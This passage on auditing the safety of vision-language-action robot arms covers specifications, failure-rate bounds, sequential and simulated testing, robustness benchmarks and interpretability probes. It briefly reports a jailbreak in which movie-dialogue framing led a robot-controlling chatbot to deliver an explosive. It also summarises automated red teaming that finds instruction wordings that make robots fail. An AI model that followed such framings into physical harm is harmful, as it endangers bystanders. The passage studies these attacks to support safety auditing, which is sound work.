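All of these formulas assume that someone can supply $d$. A VLA model receives images, and nobody knows how to write "a hand within 30 centimetres of the gripper" as a condition on 2.4 million pixel values. An auditor can precisely specify "every image in which no pixel differs by more than 1% from this photograph", but if the hand moves a centimetre, the new image falls outside that set, because the pixels along the hand's edge change from the colour of skin to the colour of the table, by far more than 1%. Akinwande and colleagues describe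 the difficulty in terms of the camera, which has no closed-form description, and replace the camera with a model that generates images from states.

For the distance to a hand there is at least a number to measure. Now take the wish that the arm should not pour water over electronics. One attempt is

$$\Box\big(\text{water}(\text{cup}) \wedge \text{electronic}(x) \wedge \text{below}(x, \text{cup}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{tilt} \le 20^\circ\big)$$

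The joint sensors give the tilt, and a depth camera can give the positions, but no sensor measures whether $x$ is electronic. The object might be a laptop, a phone under a tea towel or a hearing aid in a saucer. The auditor could train a classifier and let $\mu$ be its score. That would make the formula well defined, but the specification would then be about the score. If the classifier misses one phone in fifty, the arm can satisfy the formula on every run and still pour water on a phone.

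Only part of a rule against handing over a knife blade first can be stated geometrically. If the robot has a geometric model of the knife, the knife's pose (position and orientation) shows where the blade points, and the auditor can require it to point away from the receiving hand. But the system still has to identify which objects are knives and determine whether the person is reaching for the knife or for the bread behind it.

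### Action, decision and human-centred safety

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides robot safety into three parts. Action safety means keeping motion within physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and respecting limits on joint angles and forces. Decision safety concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. An arm that always stops in time but darts toward the table without warning could satisfy the first two and fail the third, because people near it can't predict what it will do next.

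Kim and colleagues consider the specifications for action safety relatively well understood, and argue that filters which enforce physical limits cannot detect dangers that depend on meaning, such as the danger of handing someone a knife. The line between action safety and decision safety isn't always clear. They count "not pouring coffee too fast" as decision safety, but flow rate is a physical quantity, and once somebody has judged what limit suits a given cup, a scale under the cup can check it.

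Robey and colleagues, writing in *Science Robotics*, argue that this kind of context separates robot safety from chatbot safety. A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as harmful whoever asks, but a reasonable request to a robot can be dangerous because of what is in the room. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water into a mug or onto someone's hand. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* adds that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same in both cases. Robey and colleagues therefore want explicit written rules for the models, checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

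The kettle is a weaker example than it looks, because a system that tracks hands for separation monitoring can measure whether a hand, rather than the mug, is under the spout. The researchers also cite a much harder case, in which someone framed the instructions as movie dialogue and persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device. A robot carrying a bomb can follow the same path, at the same speed and distance from every bystander, as one carrying a lunchbox, so no formula about its motion can distinguish the two.

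A robotaxi accident in San Francisco shows the same gap without any malicious instruction. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the car's perception system misclassified the situation, and the car pulled over instead of staying where it was, dragging a pedestrian. Pulling over is often sensible after an incident, but here it was safe only if nobody was caught by the car, which the system failed to establish.

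### How much distance and pose can cover

A sceptic can reply that most injuries from robots would come from motion, and that distance, speed and pose are enough to specify safe motion. *Open questions in physical AI safety* takes a similar view of collisions, and there is good evidence for it in factories. Parma and colleagues note that manufacturers have begun to sell sensors certified to track people in real time. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot system that recalculates a protective zone around each link of the arm every 0.1 seconds. Production took 11% longer than it did without interventions. A rule of this kind applies in the same way however many parameters the controller has.

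The slowdown can be much greater when people are close by most of the time. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of pick-and-place work with recorded human movements. Under the classical speed limit, the arm ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and completed 41 laps. A controller that could also swerve around the person completed 994 laps, but it strayed from its planned path, which could make it hit other equipment.

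Factories also have the advantage, not reflected in the formula, that an engineer has already decided what every object in the cell is and which ones are dangerous. ISO also leaves hazardous loads such as molten metal and acids outside its standard. In a home, nobody has done this. Even the separation rule requires the sensor to tell the cups from the hand there, because the gripper has to touch the cups and keep away from the hand. But the category "person" stays the same from house to house, and developers can test a person detector far more thoroughly than a detector for everything that water might damage.

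An auditor can often avoid the missing predicate by writing a stricter rule. "Never tilt a container unless it is over the sink" protects the phone under the tea towel even if nothing detects the phone. "Put objects down on the table and let the person pick them up" prevents the blade-first handover. An auditor can check both rules using only positions, tilt and the state of the gripper. But a robot that follows them cannot pour tea at the table or hand anyone a cup, and people may want a home robot to do those things.

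## Estimating failure rates from trials

An auditor with a specification can run the arm and count how often it violates that specification. Suppose a trial is one clearing of the table, and a strike is any contact with a dummy hand that exceeds a set force. The number of strikes depends on the cameras, delays, motors and cups as well as the controller.

### The bound after a clean run

Suppose the arm strikes the hand with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of $n$ trials without a strike is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

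$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 100, the bound is still about 3%. The 95% describes the method's reliability. Whatever the true failure rate is, an auditor using this method will report a bound below it at most one time in twenty.

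If the arm strikes the hand once in 100 trials, the auditor looks for the value of $p$ at which one strike or none would have a probability of 5%:

$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 4.7%, although the measured rate is only 1%.

If the arm clears the table ten times a day, a failure rate of 3% means it strikes a hand every three or four days. At 1 in 100,000, one arm would strike a hand about once in 27 years, but ten thousand arms would together do so about once a day. Standards set their own targets for dangerous failures, but showing that the rate is below even 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a strike, or 208 days at one trial a minute around the clock. A single strike during those trials raises the number needed to about 474,000. Using more robots would shorten the testing period, but someone would still have to put the cups back after every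 trial.

Robotics researchers usually work with far fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical number for manipulation at 10 to 60.

### Comparing controllers with fewer trials

An auditor may also have to judge whether a new controller is better than the old one. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each controller, given a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 trials each, a gap of 18 percentage points still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring controller is actually better, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). In the field's reference protocol, which the survey also describes, testers write down the success criteria beforehand, alternate between the controllers without knowing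 which is running, and have someone who didn't write the criteria score the runs.

Sequential tests save trials by letting the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method of Snyder and colleagues works like a series of bets on the new controller. The tester starts with one point, $X_0 = 1$, and after each pair of trials updates the total:

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big)$$

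Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the scores of the new and old controllers, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is the fraction of the points that the tester bets. If the new controller is no better, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 points is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and stop at 20 points, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new controller is better. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new controller succeeds are enough, because $1.5^8 = 25.6$. The actual method adjusts $\xi$ using earlier results.

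The researchers applied this to records of an earlier comparison on five real-robot tasks, which had used 500 trials. The best sequential test on plain success or failure needed 376 trials, while their test, which gave partial credit for completed subtasks, needed 286. On simulated tasks, their test reduced the number of trials from 2,000 to 598.

Partial credit is harder to define for safety. Scoring each trial by the closest distance between gripper and hand would distinguish a near miss from a trial in which the arm stayed well clear. But an arm that keeps a greater distance on average can still strike the hand more often.

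Sequential testing also cannot reduce the 300,000 clean trials needed to pass a controller. An arm with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has more than a 5% chance of completing any shorter run without a failure, so no valid 95% test can pass an arm sooner. Sequential testing does save trials when the controller is bad. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the first failure will probably come within a few thousand trials, and the tester can stop there.

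However, informal stopping rules are dangerous. An arm with a 3% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. A developer who runs ten such batches and reports only the best one has a 39% chance of reporting no failures.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but simulators get contact, friction and lighting partly wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running $n$ scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and a larger number $N$ in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, a simple version of their estimate is

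$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the simulator's average error on the paired scenes.

The researchers tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One diffusion controller had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled the other objects. With 60 paired objects, adding up to 700 simulated ones narrowed the 90% confidence interval for its average score from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken about a third more of them, so simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by about a quarter. For a fine-tuned version of π0, an early predecessor of π0.7, the reduction was just over 20%. When they limited π0 to three easier starting positions,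 the simulated scores no longer predicted the real ones, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

These savings apply to average scores. For rare strikes, the rule of three still limits what the paired trials can show. If neither the robot nor the simulator produces a strike in 60 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of scenes, by the same formula as before. Without further assumptions about the simulator, extra simulated trials can't lower the bound on real strikes below 4.9%, however many are run.

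The simulator, rather than the controller, may also cause a failure in simulation. *Beyond performance* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2025) tested Octo, a controller trained on real robots, in a simulated industrial setting. Its performance dropped markedly, although the task and the images had changed little. Some developers now use learned world models as simulators, which generate the camera images that would follow from the robot's actions. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that pretrained world models tend to underestimate how well a controller performs in reality. A model that underestimates success could still miss dangerous failures. For example, it could wrongly show the arm dropping cups and also fail to show it hitting a hand.

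### Searching for failures

A tester can also concentrate the trials on scenes where failure seems likely and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If scene $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in ordinary use and $q(s)$ in the test, each failure in that scene counts with weight

$$w(s) = \frac{P(s)}{q(s)}$$

Suppose a person reaches across the table in 1% of clearings. The tester makes this happen in half of 1,000 trials and sees ten strikes in those 500 trials and none in the other 500. Each strike has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated strike rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. If reaches occurred at their usual 1% rate, it would take about 50,000 trials to produce ten strikes. But the 500 trials without a reach only show that the strike rate in such scenes is below 0.6%, which is 30 times the estimate. The tester can therefore use fewer trials only if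 they already know that the arm is safe when nobody reaches across the table.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a small network on past runs to predict which scenes will cause failures. They use it mainly to select training data, and warn that a very concentrated selection can produce large weights. A single failure in a scene the tester rarely chose can then dominate the estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantees hold for a finite number of samples. The paper also notes that common failure-search methods usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

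Red teaming searches for failures without applying the correction. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (Karnik, Hong and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for instruction wordings that make a robot fail. From a picture of the scene, a vision-language model generates different ways to ask for a task the robot has learned. The robot tries them in simulation, and the wordings that fail go back to the model as examples for the next round. To avoid repetition, the software generates several sets of instructions and keeps the most varied.

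Their main test subject, 3D-Diffuser, succeeded on 90% of the original instructions in one benchmark and 79% in another. On the new wordings, its success rates fell to 53% and 3%. Many of the wordings also made a second controller fail, although the search had used only the first one's failures. All of these tests were in simulation, as *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) points out. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes sharp drops in success when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning.

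The 53% success rate was measured on requests chosen to make the robot fail, so it does not estimate the rate users would see. The search does show that many ordinary-sounding requests fail, and it gives the developer a list of them. If a search finds no failures, the auditor cannot use the number of attempts in the formula for clean trials, because the attempts were not a random sample of use.

### Moving the camera or the arm

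The best-known evidence on changes in the scene comes from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten controllers that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing one thing at a time. Some tests moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. Others shifted the arm's starting joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (6 to 29 degrees), or changed the lighting, background, image noise, object layout or instructions.

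Later papers ran newer controllers on the same benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0 without additional training on the altered scenes, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports one of the best overall results so far, 87.8% across all the changes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Controller | Source | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
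| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| ABot-M0 | *RoboSeed* | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 |

The 2025 paper calls the changes modest, which is fair when the camera turns by a few degrees but less so when it moves as much as 75 degrees around the scene. All four controllers score nearly the same on the original scenes, and nothing in those scores indicates that π0 would almost stop working when its arm starts in a different position.

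Newer controllers have improved unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) tests a controller that expresses its motions relative to what it sees, and reports success rates of 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with a different starting position. The controller in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds just as often when someone rewords the instructions, but its success rate falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves.

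Training on more varied scenes helps much more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting position was different. They also found that pairs of changes reduced success by more than their separate effects would predict, so an auditor cannot test each change alone and assume that the combination is safe.

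On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as with one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. It had apparently learned which motion went with each scene. A kitchen robot with this fault could pass every test of "clear the cups" and still clear them all when someone asks it to leave one. Changing the instructions exposed the fault without access to the network's internals, but someone had to think of that test.

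### What the bound covers

The bound limits the probability that one fixed version of the controller will fail in the next scene drawn from a fixed distribution. It applies when the tester has drawn the trial scenes independently from that same distribution. Any of these conditions may not hold in a real audit.

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution of scenes tested. ABot-M0 failed 65 of 2,000 runs on the original LIBERO tasks, which gives an upper bound of about 4% if the runs were independent. With a different starting position, it failed 39% of the time, about ten times the bound. An auditor can apply a bound to a new home only with a limit on how much its scenes differ from those tested. If no kind of scene is more than three times as common there as in the tests, the failure rate is at most three times the bound. But no such factor exists for a scene that never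 came up in the tests, such as one with a glass table.

**Trials in the same place may not be independent.** *Physical AI* warns that shared setups, operators and continuous operation can make results correlated. Suppose an auditor runs ten trials in each of ten kitchens, and in any given kitchen the arm either always strikes the hand or never does. If all 100 trials are clean, they count as ten, which raises the bound from 3% to 26%. Sequential tests have the same weakness. Snyder and colleagues state that theirs depends on independent trials from an unchanging distribution.

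**Retraining sets the trial count back to zero.** Even a different control rate changes the system under test, according to *Physical AI*. A developer who releases an update every month will never complete 208 days of trials on one version. The old results don't carry over even if an update is meant only to fix known failures, because such fixes can cause new ones. He et al. illustrate this with a small classification problem unrelated to robots. Training on more kinds of difficult cases raised accuracy on them from 45.4% to 77.2%. But because the training set stayed the same size, it contained fewer kinds of ordinary cases, and accuracy on those fell from 92.4% to 70.8%.

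**The failure rate can rise when inputs differ from those tested.** Suppose one wording in a million makes the arm swing through the hand. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, and it hardly matters in ordinary use. But someone who finds that wording can use it every time, which makes the failure rate 100%. People can also change the inputs without meaning any harm. After a month without being hit, they may stop pulling their hands back when the arm approaches, and the tests included few such cases.

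A runtime failure detector, such as the one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), may raise an alarm in some of these situations, but it does not make the old bound valid again.

### Why measure anyway

Researchers who favour statistical testing can accept these limits and still argue that only measurement gives evidence about the whole real system. Snyder and colleagues argue that the data, training and architecture of modern controllers are too complex to work out the value of a design change from first principles. Badithela and colleagues call real-world trials the gold standard, even though their own method is meant to reduce how many are needed. A proof or an explanation can miss whatever nobody modelled or looked for, but a trial on the real arm includes details such as a worn gripper, a late camera frame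 or a wet cup handle, even if nobody thought of them.

Mansur and colleagues had good equations for their helicopter, but only flight tests showed that its yaw margin was too small. Nobody has comparable equations for a VLA model working at a kitchen table, so an auditor has even more reason to test.

The argument is strongest for failures common enough to appear in the trials. If the arm strikes the hand once in 20 clearings, 300 trials will almost certainly reveal it, and at one a minute they take five hours. If it strikes once in 100,000, the same 300 trials have a 99.7% chance of showing no strikes. That chance would fall only to 97% if the arm struck ten times as often.

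## Finding what the controller's internal signals represent

Three hundred trials without a strike are weak evidence that an arm strikes a hand less than once in 100,000 clearings. But the network computes many activations in each trial, and a tester who only counts strikes doesn't examine them. Suppose the arm does not react to gloved hands, and missed one only because its path happened to lead elsewhere. The trial counts as a success, but an auditor who knew which activations track the distance to a hand could see that they did not respond to the gloved one.

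### Recording the activations

VLA models are transformers, networks that process their input as a sequence of tokens, such as patches of a camera image or pieces of words. Each layer receives a vector of numbers for every token, adds something to it and passes it on. The auditor runs the robot, or feeds recorded episodes through the network, and saves these vectors at a few layers.

This produces a lot of data. In π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, the backbone has 18 layers with 2,048 numbers per token, and three camera images make 768 tokens, one for each image patch. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues estimated in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (2026) that saving every token at a single layer would take about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 episodes. They therefore averaged all the tokens at each moment into one vector, a common shortcut in this kind of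 research. But a hand that covers 8 of the 768 patches contributes only about 1% of that average.

With a flow-matching or diffusion controller, the auditor also has to choose which refinement step to examine. By the last step, the action expert's input is almost the finished action chunk. When Ahmed and colleagues recorded π0.5 on a real robot, 57 to 59% of the variance in the action expert's activations at the last step came from a copy of the action it was producing. A signal found at that step may therefore represent the motion itself rather than a reason for it.

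### Reading a chosen quantity with a probe

A probe is a simple model that predicts one quantity from the activations. A linear probe for the distance to the hand is

$$\hat d = w^\top h + b$$

where $h$ is a recorded vector and $\hat d$ the predicted distance. The auditor chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the error on frames with a known distance, for example from a simulator. If a weighted sum is enough, the network has already done the hard work of extracting the distance from the pixels. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply this idea to several kinds of VLA model.

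A probe with thousands of weights can also fit its training data by accident, so the auditor should test it on whole episodes that were not in that data. If the auditor split individual frames at random instead, nearly every test frame would have a near-copy in the training set, because frames a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical. As a further check, called a control task, the auditor shuffles the labels so that each frame gets some other frame's distance, then trains the probe again. If the probe fits the shuffled labels about as well, it is flexible enough to memorise frames, and its original score is little evidence that the controller's signals represent distance.

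Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used probes to look for information about the future. OpenVLA is an open-source VLA model with 7 billion parameters that generates movements as tokens. The researchers summarised each scene as a vector $e_t$, the average of the network's initial image vectors, and trained probes on later activations to predict how it would change over the next $K$ steps:

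$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

The probes predicted the change in the scene, because the scene one step later looks so much like the present one that predicting it outright would be trivial. The data were 400 LIBERO episodes, totaling 66,931 steps. The best probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than predicting the average. Probes trained only on the initial image vectors did worse throughout, so the network's layers add information about what comes next.

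The researchers call this an internal world model, but the probe may only be detecting what the arm is about to do. That would be enough to predict how the scene will look, because in these recordings the scene changes mainly when the arm moves. An auditor wants to know what the network represents when a person reaches for a cup, and recordings without people can't show that. The reported uncertainty may also be too small. The researchers resampled blocks of consecutive steps because neighbouring steps are not independent, but their blocks were at most about 40 steps long and an episode averages 167, so the blocks may miss dependence between steps that are further apart.

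Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained probes on a version of π0.5 to predict how much of a task remained:

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the step at which the task ended. A linear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.95, and even much more flexible probes did far worse on shuffled labels. The researchers then kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple there. An arm carrying the pear was then making no progress on the stated task, but the probe's predictions hardly changed, so it had probably relied on the images alone.

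Bhardwaj and colleagues call a quantity weakly decodable if a probe predicts it well on ordinary episodes, and strongly decodable if the same probe stays accurate when someone changes the inputs that the quantity depends on. To make progress strongly decodable, they trained a new probe at a deeper layer and added examples with swapped instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary episodes was only 0.33, partly because progress was harder to read at that layer. It may also be detecting only that the instruction and the motion don't match, which would fit the labels equally well.

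A probe for the distance to a hand could fail in the same way. If people in the recordings usually sit on the far side of the table, the distance shrinks whenever the arm stretches out, so a probe could predict the distance well from the arm's posture alone. The auditor should move the hand while the arm stays still, then the arm while the hand stays still, and check that the probe predicts the distance correctly both times.

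### What an average error hides

Suppose the probe passes all these tests. Its error is 1 cm in 99 frames out of 100 and 8 cm in the other one, and the gripper must stay at least 5 cm from the hand. If the distances in the test vary with a standard deviation of 15 cm, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.99 \times 1^2 + 0.01 \times 8^2}{15^2} = 0.993$$

Without any of the 8 cm errors, the score would be 0.996, so it barely reflects them. But when the probe predicts 10 cm, the hand could be 2 cm away. To be sure the hand is at least 5 cm away, the auditor would have to require a prediction of at least 13 cm, and an arm that keeps that far away can't pick up a cup standing next to someone's fingers. If the network processes two frames a second, an 8 cm error in one frame in a hundred means one every 50 seconds on average.

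The large errors would not be spread evenly either. They might occur when a cup hides the fingers and continue until the fingers are visible again. As with repeated trials in one kitchen, the effective sample size is then the number of episodes. A hundred one-minute episodes give 12,000 predictions, but even if none of these is off by more than 5 cm, up to 3% of all episodes could contain an error that large. A guarantee would need a limit on the largest error over a stated set of scenes, which a sample of frames cannot provide.

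Even a perfect probe shows only that the distance can be calculated from the activations. The arm's motion might not depend on it. For example, when Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the activations toward more progress, π0.5 did not produce the motions of a later stage of the task.

### Building a dictionary of features

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares VLA models with controllers that also predict future scenes, adds that probes alone do not provide a common set of features for comparing networks. A sparse autoencoder builds a set of features, called a dictionary, from the activations without labels.

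It looks for directions in the activation vector because the individual numbers are hard to interpret. A network represents more quantities than it has numbers per vector, so it spreads each quantity over many numbers, and each number takes part in many quantities. In the version that Ahmed and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature values $f_i(x)$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

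$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = b_{dec} + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i, \qquad \alpha_i(x) = \gamma_i f_i(x)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has a direction $u_i$ of length one and a scale $\gamma_i$, and $\alpha_i$ measures how active it is. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(x) = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few features. On OpenVLA, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, the dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 were active for a typical token. Swann and colleagues enforced sparsity directly in their encoder for the π0.5 backbone by keeping the 100 largest of about 2,000 values and setting the rest to zero.

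### Naming features when the output is a motion

In a language model, researchers can name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, or by checking which words it makes more likely. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is harder for robots because a motor command has no dictionary meaning, and its effect may become clear only after many further steps. Matching internal directions to words still works in some cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* did this for OpenVLA and π0 and found directions related to how fast and which way the robot moves.

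Swann and colleagues named features by watching video next to a plot of each feature's activity. In a random sample of 120 features from six dictionaries, they judged that 95 matched a recognisable event or visual state. One feature becomes active whenever the gripper grasps or places something, so it activates twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another feature's activity rises steadily as the arm carries an object toward its destination.

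But a name that fits the most striking clips may not fit the rest. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) had a vision-language model describe the moments when a feature's activity rose, then tested whether the description could pick out such moments in new clips. They used AUROC, the chance that a clip with the feature scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The descriptions averaged 0.76, compared with 0.58 when shuffled. One description, of an open gripper approaching a moka pot it had not yet grasped, scored 0.42, although it sounds as plausible as the others.

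Jin and colleagues start from events in the robot's motion instead. They reduce the gripper's path to the fewest waypoints whose connecting straight lines stay within a set distance of the real path. These waypoints tend to mark moments such as a grasp or a release. Within each task, the software groups waypoints with similar camera images, robot state and timing, and drops groups that appear in fewer than half of the runs. It then scores every feature by whether its activity spikes, rises or falls around the events in a group. With this method, nobody has to inspect thousands of features by hand, and the events do not depend on the dictionary.

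The method misses events that don't change the gripper's path. Jin and colleagues give the example of a slipping object. If a person's hand enters the scene and the arm carries on as before, the path contains no waypoint for the hand's arrival. An auditor would most want to study this case.

### General features or memorised episodes

Swann and colleagues found that most features, though interpretable, were tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task. They called these features memorised. To sort thousands of them, they labelled 30 by hand for each training dataset and fitted a formula. For LIBERO it is

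$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability. In the episodes where a feature is active, $o$ is how often it switches on, $a$ its average peak activity and $\ell$ the average fraction of the episode that each activation lasts. The share of all episodes in which it is active is $c$. At the layer they studied most, the formula classed 98.4% of π0.5's features as memorised for the version trained on LIBERO. The equivalent for DROID, a set of recordings from many real settings, gave 94.9%. For OpenVLA it was 99.5%.

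If this is right, it makes auditing harder, because a controller that relies on memorised scenes may behave well in every kitchen tested and badly in the next one. Similarly, π0 nearly stopped working when its arm started in a different position.

Narrow data partly explain why so few features counted as general. Swann and colleagues had 1,693 LIBERO episodes covering 40 tasks in only about 20 visual settings, far less variety than the text used to train a language model. Averaged over four backbone layers, 2.6% of features counted as general for LIBERO and 10.8% for DROID. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can also misclassify rare but meaningful features. For example, if a feature switches on once whenever a hand comes close, and this happens in 2% of episodes, the formula's first three terms give it a 9% chance of being general, however reliably it detects hands.

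Ahmed and colleagues attribute the result to Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged all tokens and named features by eye. Ahmed and colleagues instead fitted a dictionary to individual tokens and wrote a list of concepts beforehand, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The feature then had to meet the same thresholds on new episodes, with at least 50 activations from at least five episodes and no more than half of the activations from any one episode.

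For π0.5 in simulation, 42 to 53 concepts per task had a feature that passed. Individual activation numbers passed for 13 to 16 concepts, and random directions for 8 to 11. On a real robot putting a pot and its lid on a stove, features in the backbone passed for 14 concepts, while neither alternative passed for any. On OpenVLA, some names held on a task left out of the analysis. These tests check a name much better than watching video does. But the 5% threshold is low. A feature named "hand near the gripper" could pass and still be inactive in 95% of the cases where a hand is near, so its inactivity would not show that no hand was near.

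The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one group counted features and the other counted concepts. In the stove task, at most 150 of the 8,192 features in the backbone's dictionary (under 2%) kept a name, including those for concepts that apply to the whole image. That is close to the share that Swann and colleagues called general for LIBERO. The remaining features are not necessarily memorised, because the naming rule can only assign names from its list.

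It is still unclear whether averaging the tokens causes the difference. Jin and colleagues cite *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, by Grant, Zhao and Wang, for the finding that keeping tokens separate is essential to preserving a VLA model's actions. However, when Swann and colleagues also tried separating the tokens, they found the features generally harder to interpret, though they still averaged the patches within each camera image. No ablation in the main text of Ahmed and colleagues' paper restores the averaging alone. Fitting both kinds of dictionary to the same recordings, and applying both definitions to each, would do much to settle the question.

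### Activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained

The rebuilt vector $\hat x$ never exactly matches the original $x$, and the difference may contain information the robot needs. In Ahmed and colleagues' simulated tests, the dictionaries for π0.5 left about a quarter of the variance unexplained on new layouts. On the real robot, the backbone dictionaries left about 2% unexplained, but those for the action expert left 31 to 43%.

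To test how much the missing part matters, Jin and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones while the simulated robot was working. The table gives the percentage of LIBERO tasks completed.

| Layer replaced | Variance explained | Original network | With rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0 | 0.2 |
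| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0 | 34.8 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4 | 97.2 |

OpenVLA stopped working even though the dictionary explained almost all the variance, while π0.5 was unaffected even though more of its variance was left unexplained. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's action tokens. Each movement consists of seven tokens with 256 possible values each, and a small error can make the network choose a different value. The arm usually slowed almost to a stop, after which the images no longer changed and the arm stayed there. A few very long vectors may also have inflated the percentages of variance explained. Ahmed and colleagues excluded two tokens from their OpenVLA dictionary because those tokens had far longer vectors than the others.

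The π0.5 result suggests that the rebuilt activations preserve the information needed to complete tasks, but it does not show that they preserve everything relevant to safety. LIBERO has no human hands to avoid, so a network that had lost all information about hands would score just as well.

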